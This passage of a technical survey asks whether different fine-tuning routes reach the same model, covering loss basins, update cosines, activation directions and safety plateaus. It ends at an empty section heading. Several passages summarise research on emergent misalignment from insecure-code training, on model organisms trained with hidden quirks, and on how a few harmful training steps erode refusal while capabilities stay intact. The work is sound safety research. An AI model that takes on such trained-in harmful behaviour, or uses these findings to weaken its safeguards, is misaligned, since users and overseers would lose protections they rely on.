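# Fine-tuning basins: do different training routes reach the same behaviour?

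## What it means for two fine-tuned models to be the same

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after pretraining, its long first stage of training. It is usually done to give the model a narrower behaviour, such as a politer tone, skill at arithmetic or a habit of mentioning submarines. A developer can produce most such behaviours by more than one route. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Reinforcement learning, of which group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common variety, scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Gradient-free search tries random changes to the model and moves towards those that score well. A prompt, which is a written instruction placed before the conversation, often produces similar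 behaviour without any training.

Different training routes can yield models that pass the same test. Researchers call two such models "the same" in at least three senses: the models lie in the same region of low loss, training changed them in the same direction, or they behave alike on inputs that the training data did not cover. Two models can be the same in one of these senses but not in the others.

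### Weights, loss and activations

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a chain of multiplications and additions. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and a language model has billions of them. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per weight.

The loss measures how badly the model's outputs fit the training data. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Training usually uses small random batches of data, so two runs from the same checkpoint take different paths if their random seeds differ. A training route consists of the data, the loss function, the optimiser, the seed, the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) and the choice of which weights can change.

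That last choice matters more than it may seem, because many fine-tuning runs leave the original weights frozen. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns and adds to it the product of two small trained matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and the rank $r$ is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses $r = 8$ for matrices whose sides run to about 4,096. A square matrix of that size holds some 16.8 million weights, while its $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 between them. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) puts the possible saving in trainable weights at a factor of 10,000. The price is that most changes to the matrix are now out of reach.

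Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed once training stops. The most useful activations here form the residual stream, a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that every layer reads and adds to.

### A model with two weights

Take a model whose output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. It starts at $(w_1, w_2) = (0,0)$, and its whole training set is one example: the input $(1,1)$ with target 1. With squared error as the loss,

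$$L(w_1,w_2) = (w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2,$$

which is 1 at the start and 0 everywhere on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$.

Route P trains only $w_1$ and ends at $(1,0)$, while route Q trains only $w_2$ and ends at $(0,1)$. Both models fit the data perfectly, and their updates are perpendicular. Every point on the line between them, such as the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$, also has zero loss, so the two models lie in the same basin. On the new input $(1,0)$, however, model P outputs 1 and model Q outputs 0. Two models can therefore share a basin even when their updates are unrelated and they behave differently.

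The two outputs differ by $x_1 - x_2$ on any input. They are therefore identical whenever the two coordinates are equal, as they always are in the training data, and no number of such test inputs will reveal a difference between the models.

A third route, gradient descent on both weights at once, ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$ because the gradient is the same for each weight. The resulting model gives a third answer on the input $(1,0)$, which is 0.5. The routes led to different answers because the training data allowed more than one perfect solution. Adding a second training example, say the input $(1,0)$ with target 1, would leave the weights $(1,0)$ as the only perfect solution, and every route able to reach it would have to end there. This two-weight example doesn't show how much freedom real fine-tuning data leave in a model with billions of weights.

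### Same basin

A basin is a connected region of weight space in which the loss stays low. Definitions differ on how low the loss must be and what shape the region must have. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines a basin as the points around a minimum where the loss is less than a chosen $\epsilon$ above its value at the minimum. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) requires a roughly convex region, in which the loss at any weighted average of points exceeds the same weighted average of their losses by at most $\epsilon$.

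Nobody can map such a region in billions of dimensions. The usual test is to walk the straight line from one model to the other and record the loss on the way. Write $W_P$ and $W_Q$ for the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\alpha W_P + (1-\alpha) W_Q\big) - \big(\alpha L(W_P) + (1-\alpha) L(W_Q)\big) \Big],$$

the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is zero or falls below a stated tolerance. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, who worked with image classifiers and measured classification error in place of loss, checked 30 evenly spaced points on each line and counted anything under 2% as connected.

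Juneja and colleagues use the formula above (and a stricter variant, the convexity gap, which looks for the worst barrier on any stretch of the line). Frankle and colleagues instead subtract the plain mean of the two ends' losses, as do Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, and *BUMP* (2026), both for models of about equal loss. Song and Zheng subtract the loss of the worse end. All three definitions agree when the ends have equal loss, but otherwise they can disagree about whether there is a barrier at all. For example, if the loss runs from 0.2 at one end through 0.55 halfway to 0.6 at the other, the barrier is 0.15 with the weighted average, 0.2 with the plain mean, and zero with the worse end. Fine-tuned models from different routes often have unequal losses, so the choice of definition matters.

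Two models can lie in the same valley even if there is a barrier on the straight line between them. A curved path of low loss may join them, as earlier work on image classifiers found. If the models were pretrained separately, a difference in the order of their internal units can be enough to create a barrier.

### Same direction of change

The weight update is the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights, $\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_0$. To compare two updates, lay each out as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between them:

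$$\cos(\Delta W_P, \Delta W_Q) = \frac{\Delta W_P \cdot \Delta W_Q}{\lVert \Delta W_P \rVert \, \lVert \Delta W_Q \rVert}.$$

This update cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, so an update and one twice as long score 1, even if the longer one badly overshoots. In the two-weight model, P and Q score 0, and each scores about 0.71 against the route that trains both weights. With LoRA, the comparison has to use the product $BA$, since many pairs of $B$ and $A$ give the same product and therefore the same model.

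Measured cosines range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. In a model of four billion weights, *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.97 between SFT and two closely related methods, but only about 0.06 between SFT and DPO. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports a cosine of around 0.0001 between the updates of a gradient-free search and of GRPO. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is roughly 0.00002 for three billion weights. A cosine of 0.0001 is therefore several times larger than chance would give, though the updates are still almost perpendicular, and 0.06 indicates considerably more overlap than its small size suggests.

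Direction can also refer to activations, and here a prompted model can enter the comparison. Researchers run one model on the same questions under two opposed prompts, for instance one that asks for altruism and one that asks for selfishness, and average the difference. For layer $\ell$ the prompt-derived direction is

$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( h_i^{+(\ell)} - h_i^{-(\ell)} \big),$$

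where $h_i^{+(\ell)}$ and $h_i^{-(\ell)}$ are the activations on the $i$-th pair of responses, averaged over the tokens of each response. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps only those pairs in which a second language model, rating each response from 0 to 100, gave the first at least 50 and the second less. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions and five wordings of each instruction, so that the average depends less on one turn of phrase.

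The fine-tuning shift is the matching quantity for training. It holds the text fixed and changes the weights, whereas the prompt-derived direction holds the weights fixed and changes the prompt:

$$s^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big( h_{\text{tuned}}^{(\ell)}(x_j) - h_{\text{start}}^{(\ell)}(x_j) \big).$$

Both are vectors in the same space, so the cosine between them is well defined. In the two-weight model, the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ can crudely serve as activations. On the training input, route P shifts them by $(1,0)$ and route Q by $(0,1)$, so the shifts are perpendicular even though the outputs are identical.

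A direction in a model's activations can accompany a trait without producing it. The standard check is steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between a model's activations in its ordinary assistant role and its activations when prompted to play other characters. They then added multiples of this vector at a middle layer, at every token. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, which is evidence that the direction helps determine whether a model stays in the assistant role.

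### Same behaviour on new inputs

Behaviour can only be the same relative to some set of inputs. Much of the relevant work uses model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to show an odd or unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) defines the rate of a behaviour in a model $M$ as

$$r(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathbb{1}\{M(x) \text{ shows the behaviour}\}\big],$$

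that is, the share of prompts drawn from a collection $D$ on which the behaviour appears. One measurement uses prompts that contain the trigger, the feature meant to bring the behaviour out. A second uses prompts with the trigger taken away, because a model that mentions submarines in every conversation would also score perfectly on military ones. Two models that match on both rates have still only been compared on those two collections. The stronger claim is that they share a behavioural mode, a pattern that holds across many inputs, including inputs unlike the training data.

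The best-known case in which the difference matters is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes and found that the models also behaved in toxic ways on general prompts unrelated to code. The effect did not arise with secure code, or with insecure code framed as educational. Since models trained with and without the educational framing both learn from insecure code, a test of coding alone could miss the difference in how they respond to general prompts.

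The senses are less neatly related in real networks than in the example. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, concludes that models can behave alike while their internal representations differ, and that measures of the two need not correlate. The only safe inference is that where behaviour differs markedly, some measure of the internals should differ too. Frankle and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers that shared the first part of their training and then saw the data in different orders. The barrier between them shrank as the shared part grew longer, and eventually vanished. In ordinary networks, the number of test images on which a pair disagreed showed no relation to the barrier.

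Networks with most of their weights deleted disagreed less once the barrier between them was gone. In one such case, disagreements fell from about 1,100 images to about 350, and only part of that drop came from better accuracy. Juneja and colleagues also found that text classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint tended to rely on different shortcuts when they were on opposite sides of a barrier. Basin membership is therefore sometimes informative about behaviour, but inferring one from the other requires a test.

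### Why the question matters

The most practical reason is merging, which combines the weights of several models into one with little or no further training. Crisostomi estimates that about 30% of the models on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard were made by merging. Song and Zheng attribute its success to the tendency of models fine-tuned from one checkpoint to stay close together in one basin. By their bound, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most $\tfrac{\kappa}{8}\lVert W_P - W_Q\rVert^2$, where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss surface.

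For the two-weight model, that bound is 1 but the true excess is 0, because P and Q are separated along the floor of the trough. Closeness is therefore sufficient for a harmless average, but not necessary. Even a harmless average can behave differently from both parents. The average of P and Q outputs 0.5 on the input $(1,0)$, which neither parent does. Another common method, adding both updates to the starting point, gives the weights $(1,1)$. The resulting model outputs 2 on the training input and is as wrong as the untrained model.

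Safety researchers study one model organism and hope that what they learn holds for other models with the same behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small models (about one billion weights) one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a fixation on submarines in military contexts. They used seven methods to train in each quirk. Six were applied after normal training had ended: SFT on chat transcripts, SFT on synthetic documents and DPO, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh integrated the quirk into the model's original DPO stage. The team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions showed the quirk about equally often, within six percentage points of the seventh method's version in all but one group.

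They then tried to discover each quirk from the model's internals. The results varied widely between versions with matched behaviour, and the ranking of the methods was not consistent across quirks or base models. One method used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk by imitating a trained model's transcripts.

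Shuffling the order of the training data changed little, which suggests that the differences come from the method rather than chance, although the team had the resources to run that check for only one quirk. The methods differ in both their data and their loss functions, so the experiment cannot show which is responsible. Either way, the fact that two models show a behaviour at the same rate is weak evidence that their internals are the same, which matters to anyone who wants to generalise from a single model organism.

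If a prompt put a model in the same state as training does, researchers could study the prompted version and skip the training, but the behavioural evidence so far is discouraging. Szablewski and colleagues built both prompted and trained versions of their quirks. The prompted versions showed the quirk on up to 12.5% of prompts where it did not belong, compared with at most 1.0% for the trained versions. Rewording the prompts did not fix this, and the team left the prompted models out of its main results.

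*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a different kind of gap between prompting and fine-tuning. A model told to "act paranoid" mixed its performance with refusals and reminders that it was an AI, while a model fine-tuned for paranoia gave paranoid readings of ambiguous situations without either. That contrast is qualitative, and a better prompt might narrow it. Neither result rules out that prompting and training move the activations in a similar direction, but by different amounts or with different precision about when to do so.

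### Which evidence bears on which sense

Most experiments measure only one kind of sameness. Two models may behave differently on new inputs even if the barrier between them is zero, or behave alike even if the cosine between their updates is near zero.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Sense of sameness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and perturbation tests | Work out or measure how far weights can move before the loss rises | Same basin |
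| Interpolation | Measure the loss on the line between two models | Same basin |
| Comparison of weight updates | Compute update cosines and related measures | Same direction, in weights |
| Prompts as temporary weight changes | Derive the weight change that would have the same effect as a prompt | Same direction, in weights |
| Prompt-derived directions against fine-tuning shifts | Compare the two vectors in activation space | Same direction, in activations |
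| Interventions during training | Add or remove a direction while training runs, then test the result | Whether a shared direction affects behaviour |
| Behavioural tests | Try inputs unlike the training data | Same behaviour |

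## Theory and perturbation tests: the shape and size of a basin

Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually have little or no loss barrier between them, largely because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance, over which the loss has little room to rise and fall again.

### Why a short line leaves little room for a barrier

Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes along a line. It is positive where the loss bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the loss at the point $\alpha W_P + (1-\alpha)W_Q$. If the curvature is never negative on the line, $g$ is convex, so it never exceeds the weighted average of its end values and the barrier is zero. A positive barrier therefore requires negative curvature somewhere on the line.

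Suppose the curvature never falls below $-\mu$ and the models are a distance $d$ apart. Because $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 over that distance, $g''(\alpha) \ge -\mu d^2$. Adding $\tfrac12\mu d^2\alpha^2$ to $g$ cancels the worst of the negative curvature, so the sum is convex and lies on or below the straight line joining its ends. Rearranging gives

$$g(\alpha) - \big[\alpha g(1) + (1-\alpha) g(0)\big] \;\le\; \frac{\mu d^2}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha) \;\le\; \frac{\mu d^2}{8}.$$

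With $\mu = 10$ and $d = 0.1$, the barrier is at most $10 \times 0.01 / 8 = 0.0125$. Doubling the distance quadruples the limit.

Song and Zheng's bound for averaged models has the same form, but its constant limits positive as well as negative curvature, and it assumes that both models have nearly stopped improving. Neither condition is necessary. In the two-weight model, the loss has no negative curvature, so $\mu = 0$ and the bound is 0, compared with 1 from their version.

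How much this guarantees depends on how far real fine-tuning moves the weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured this distance for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, moved the model by 0.25 at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and by 3.14 at $10^{-5}$. Two runs that each end within $r$ of the checkpoint are at most $2r$ apart, so the barrier between them is at most $\mu r^2/2$. If $\mu$ were 10, this limit would be 0.31 at the lower learning rate and 49 at the higher one, which is too large to rule out any barrier of interest.

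The value of $\mu$ is the weak point. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) traced the loss of Qwen3-8B on a sentiment task along 100 random directions, and the curves were plainly non-convex. Curvature estimates from 8,000 directions included positive and negative values and ranged over eight orders of magnitude. Each estimate divides a tiny difference in loss by the square of a 0.0001 step, which magnifies rounding error, and its size depends on how the random directions are scaled. The estimates therefore don't give a usable value of $\mu$, but they make it unsafe to assume that $\mu$ is small.

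Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, use only the curvature at the two ends. They estimate the height of the loss curve halfway along as $d^2/8$ times the average end curvature in the direction of the line. This is consistent with the limit from negative curvature. The ends normally have positive curvature, but a loss that climbs away from both ends has to turn over in between, which requires negative curvature. Their estimates were roughly right for image classifiers, but the formula is an approximation, not a limit. For the one-weight loss $(w^2-1)^2$, whose minima lie at $-1$ and $1$, it gives a barrier of 4, while the true barrier is 1 and the limit from negative curvature is 2.

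Singh and colleagues also traced how a barrier forms between classifiers. When a pair separated at initialisation, a wide ridge of high error lay between them throughout training. When a pair separated later, the barrier was lower, as Frankle and colleagues had found, and the angle between the weights was smaller. Two fine-tuning runs share all of pretraining, so they are an extreme case of late separation.

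So when the updates are small enough, there is almost guaranteed to be no barrier between two models, and its absence is very weak evidence that they behave the same way. Curvature limits how far the loss can rise above the weighted average of the two models' losses, but not how much those losses can differ. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a chatbot to refuse medical questions and another to answer them, then measures the loss on examples of refusal along the straight line between their weights. The loss might climb steadily from 0.1 at the first model to 5 at the second without ever exceeding the weighted average, so the barrier would be zero even though the two models behave in opposite ways.

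*Neural Thickets* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that the neighbourhood of a large pretrained model is dense with specialists, each better than the original at some task. Its method samples random perturbations of the weights, keeps the best scorers and takes a majority vote of their answers. The results are competitive with GRPO. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but disputed the explanation. They froze the model and added a random bias to its output scores, which matched or beat full perturbation on most reasoning tasks. Varied answers, combined with selection and voting, can therefore produce the gains without any nearby specialists.

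### The tangent approximation

For a small enough update $\Delta$, a network's output is nearly linear in its weights:

$$f(x; W_0 + \Delta) \approx f(x; W_0) + J(x)\,\Delta.$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ lists how much each output changes per unit change in each weight, starting from the checkpoint. Lazy training is training that stays within the range where this linear approximation holds. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, are both convex in the model's raw outputs, so when those outputs are linear in $\Delta$, the loss is also convex in $\Delta$ and has no barrier along any line. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) suggested lazy training as a possible explanation for zero barriers.

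The approximation also implies that the outputs of two connected models on an input $x$ differ by $J(x)(\Delta_P - \Delta_Q)$. If both models fit the training data perfectly, this difference must be zero on the training inputs, but not necessarily on others. For the two-weight model, the formula again gives a difference of $x_1 - x_2$.

For some routes, the approximation does predict a single destination. With squared error, gradient descent on all the weights can move only in directions given by the training examples' Jacobians, and the only perfect fit it can reach that way is the one closest to the checkpoint. Runs that differ only in the order of the data should therefore end at the same point, provided that they reach a perfect fit. Changing the data or freezing some of the weights can change the destination, as routes P and Q show. Using Adam, the optimiser behind most language-model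 training, can also change it, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately.

These predictions hold only where the linear approximation is accurate. Its error grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, because the Jacobian changes as the weights do. The theory fits best for infinitely wide networks, in which the movement needed to learn a new task shrinks towards zero. Real models fit it less well. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty during fine-tuning to encourage linear behaviour, and cites earlier results in which ordinary fine-tuning did not always show it. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) found regions of nearly linear behaviour in language models, but their structure depended strongly on the task and the size of the perturbation.

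Older research measured how many directions fine-tuning needs. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of directions in which training can still reach nearly its full performance. Researchers measure it by training a small set of numbers that a fixed random map spreads over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension turned out to be small for pretrained language models, which helped to motivate LoRA. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) still uses the idea, training a LoRA adapter very briefly on a few reasoning examples to find the directions that dominate learning.

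A low intrinsic dimension suggests that there are a great many good solutions, rather than one that every route reaches. If a random low-dimensional slice through the checkpoint usually contains a good solution, different slices must usually contain different ones, because two such slices almost never meet except at the checkpoint.

### When a local change must spill over

Short distances do not confine the effects of training to the training topic. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, proved a lower limit on how much fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model's outputs elsewhere. They measure spillover as half the average squared change in output on some other collection of inputs. The limit depends on three quantities:

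- $\lVert r_0 \rVert$ is the gap between the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples before training and the new targets.
- $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that those outputs can change per unit of movement in the weights.
- $\gamma$ is the tangent-space overlap. Take every direction that the fine-tuning examples' Jacobians supply, and find the one that alters the outputs on the other inputs least. $\gamma$ is the size of that alteration (root mean square) per unit of movement.

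With the scale of the outputs set to 1, the theorem reads

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x \big\lVert f(x;W_{\text{tuned}}) - f(x;W_0)\big\rVert^2 \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2,$$

where $c$ is a fixed positive constant. To close the gap, the weights must move by at least about $\lVert r_0\rVert/\sigma_{\max}$. If every available direction also alters the outputs elsewhere, they have to change by at least about $\gamma$ times that distance.

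In the two-weight model, gradient descent on the example $(1,1)$ moves the weights along the diagonal. The gap is 1 and $\sigma_{\max}$ is $\sqrt2$. For the input $(1,0)$, $\gamma^2 = \tfrac12$, so the bracket squared is $\tfrac14$. The output rises from 0 to 0.5, which makes the spillover $\tfrac18$. For the input $(1,-1)$, the overlap is zero and the output does not change, whereas route P changes it to 1 and route Q changes it to $-1$. Freezing a weight changes the directions in which training can move the weights, and therefore which other inputs are affected.

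The proof covers gradient descent on squared error, with few examples, independent Jacobians that change slowly, and a small enough starting gap. It doesn't cover standard language-model training, which uses cross-entropy and Adam. The limit also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because $\gamma$ comes from the least harmful direction.

The experiments are even smaller, though they use Adam. Awasthi and colleagues pretrained linear models, two-layer networks and models with a single attention layer on two synthetic populations of inputs, A and B. They then changed the targets for a few examples from A, fine-tuned on those examples and measured the effect on B, or spillover. Inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the team varied how many of the six directions the populations shared. With 32 examples and no shared directions, spillover was 0.0026 in the linear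 model and 0.0062 in the attention model. With all six directions shared, it was about 0.15 in both. Penalizing weight movement kept the weights closer to their starting point, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

Awasthi and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for emergent misalignment and say that it needs testing in real language models. It would explain why an effect spreads beyond its training topic. The bound doesn't explain why the spread should take the form of general malice, or establish whether two training routes would spread the effect in the same way.

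### What random noise reveals

Another way to study the region around a model is to add random noise to its weights and measure how its behaviour changes. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) did this with popular open models and introduced the term "safety basin". The models stayed as safe as before throughout a neighbourhood of their original weights, while their capabilities peaked at the original weights and declined gradually as the noise grew. *AsFT* (2025) later defined the term formally. It takes a bounded patch of a plane that passes through the model's weights along two random directions, and defines the basin as the part of that patch where the rate of successful attacks stays below a threshold.

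Chen and colleagues extended the test to other abilities. They used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, and four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for coding and AdvBench for refusing harmful requests. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight. Scores changed little up to a certain noise level and then dropped sharply, rather than declining gradually. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general knowledge score at 0.76 up to $\sigma = 0.0015$, and the safety score stayed perfect up to 0.001. The coding score started at 0.88 and was still 0.80 at $\sigma = 0.003$, but fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006.

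Larger models had wider plateaus. Qwen2.5-0.5B hardly had one, and Qwen2.5-32B's was nearly twice as wide as Qwen2.5-7B's. To check that a few random directions were representative, the team ran a statistical test with 100,000 samples, which gave 99% confidence that safety was fully preserved in more than 90% of directions for Qwen2.5-7B at $\sigma = 0.01$. The paper gives the noise level at which the average safety score stays above 0.9 as 0.003 in one passage and 0.03 in another, so the shape of the plateau is better established than its width.

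The basin Chen and colleagues describe also differs from a basin in the likelihood loss. Their benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, and a right answer stays right until the noise is large enough to overturn it. When they used likelihood instead, the surface was smooth, and they say the choice of measure is the main reason *Navigating the Safety Landscape* found a gradual decline. But they argue that the plateau is more than a rounding effect. At $\sigma = 0.01$, noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B refused a request for help with hacking in noticeably different words, even though the decoding was deterministic. This is good evidence that the refusal is more stable than its wording. But the loss may still vary across a plateau in benchmark scores, and two models on the plateau could have a loss barrier between them.

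Chen and colleagues describe the plateaus as nested. In their account, pretraining creates a wide basin for basic abilities, and later training creates nearby, often narrower basins for safety, mathematics and coding. The safety plateau is about as wide as the basic one in Llama and Qwen but much narrower in Mistral, while the coding plateau is narrow in both Llama and Qwen. These measurements show that some abilities tolerate more noise than others in a finished chat model. They don't show which stage of training created each plateau, because the team tested no base models, on the grounds that these can't hold the conversations the benchmarks require.

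### Wide in most directions, narrow in a few

Noise with only $\sigma = 0.003$ per weight adds up to a total distance of about 251 over seven billion weights. Chen and colleagues take this distance as the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's basin and compare it with how far training moves the weights.

| Pair of models | Distance | Share of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 | 0.03% |
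| Qwen2.5-7B before and after Alpaca, learning rate $3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after Alpaca, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 3.14 | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat model and its base model | 25.98 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official further fine-tune | 152.06 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a DeepSeek model distilled into it | 358.99 | 143% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 | 725% |

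They conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, though the DeepSeek model, at 359, is an exception. The larger problem is that a radius measured with random noise is weak evidence of how far the basin extends in the direction that training takes.

In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random step has only about $1/n$ of its squared length along any one direction. If a loss with 10,000 weights has a curvature of 100 in one direction and is flat in all the others, a random step of length 1 raises it by about $\tfrac12 \times 100 / 10{,}000 = 0.005$. A step of the same length along the steep direction raises it by 50. Training steps follow the gradient, which points along directions that change the model's outputs, and random noise hardly tests those directions.

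A basin can therefore be both sharp and wide. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines sharpness as the curvature in the steepest direction, and a wide basin as one where the loss rises slowly in most directions. *From Weeks to Hours* directly measures how a basin varies by direction. It pushes the model along each of its LoRA directions until the loss curve reaches an inflection point, where the curvature changes sign, and finds that the distance to that point varies.

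Chen and colleagues looked for the worst direction by adjusting a perturbation of the same length as the random noise to do as much damage as possible. Every ability they tested had collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. They then tried directions that real training takes in Qwen2.5-7B. The direction towards Qwen2.5-7B-1M, trained on data similar to the original, gave a plateau much like that for random noise. The Alpaca direction gave a narrower plateau with steeper sides. The direction from ten steps of training on harmful examples from AdvBench destroyed safety quickly, while the scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

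They also compared the gradients from the insecure and secure code datasets of the emergent misalignment experiments. General knowledge stayed intact over a similarly wide range along both directions, but safety held over a much narrower range along the insecure one. This fits the finding that models trained on insecure code stay capable while becoming broadly harmful. However, the test only covers gradient directions at the starting checkpoint, and AdvBench only measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is one part of emergent misalignment. Measurements along specific directions are more relevant to training than measurements under random noise. Examples include accuracy along the updates of evolution strategies (a gradient-free search) and GRPO, and curvature along a persona subspace.

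A theorem links the random and worst cases. Let $p$ be a model's average score, between 0 and 1, over random noise of scale $\sigma$. After any fine-tuning that moves the weights by a distance $D$, the average score under the same noise is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result comes from randomised smoothing, a technique for proving that classifiers resist small changes to their inputs. Averaging over noise blurs the score, and a blurred score can't change abruptly in any direction.

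The theorem guarantees little unless the movement is very small, because it compares the distance moved with $\sigma$ itself, 0.003, and not with the total length of the noise, 251. If $p = 0.9$, it guarantees a score of 0.83 after a movement of 0.001 and 0.61 after 0.003. After 0.071, the shortest distance in the table, the guaranteed score is practically zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region. The guarantee also applies to the average score of noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, not to the score of the fine-tuned model itself.

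Width in random directions may still have practical value. Chen and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights while adding noise to the weights at each gradient calculation, which widened its basin. They then fine-tuned this model and a normally trained copy on Alpaca and measured the loss of each on the pretraining text. The loss rose from 2.97 to 3.37 in the noise-trained model and from 2.94 to 3.49 in the other. At least at this small scale, training the model to tolerate random noise also reduced forgetting during fine-tuning, which does not move the weights in a random direction.

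## Interpolation between models fine-tuned from one checkpoint

Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are usually close enough together to have little or no loss barrier between them, but only measuring the loss along the straight line between them can confirm this. The best-known exception is BERT, an early language model. Fine-tuned copies that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended up on opposite sides of a barrier and relied on different shortcuts.

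### The procedure

Interpolation mixes the weights of two models, P and Q, that share an architecture and a checkpoint, at a series of proportions $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every weight in the mixture is 10% of P's value plus 90% of Q's. Each mixture is a complete model that nobody trained, and it can run on the same examples as P and Q. Researchers choose a dataset and a metric, such as the loss on held-out examples of the training task, and measure P, Q and every mixture. They then calculate the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the average of P's and Q's losses, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture.

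Suppose P has a loss of 0.40 and Q a loss of 0.60. The mixture halfway between them has a loss of 0.70, against a weighted average of 0.50, so the excess is 0.20. A quarter of the way from Q to P, the loss is 0.65 and the weighted average is 0.55, so the excess is 0.10. If no other mixture has a larger excess, the barrier is 0.20. For accuracy, the barrier is the largest drop below the weighted average.

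Studies differ in how finely they sample the line. Juneja and colleagues moved in steps of one tenth, which gives nine mixtures between the ends, and tested each on the same 512 random examples. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested 24 mixtures. They set no threshold for a significant drop in performance because they considered their results clear enough without one.

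The test became popular through work on image classifiers. Frankle and colleagues used it to study pruned networks, which have most of their weights deleted. According to Juneja and colleagues, those networks matched the full network's performance only when runs with different seeds were linearly connected. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang then applied the test to fine-tuning in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). Image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were connected, but models trained from scratch had barriers between them even if they started from the same random weights. These results suggested that pretraining puts a model in a basin and fine-tuning keeps it there.

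### BERT's two clusters

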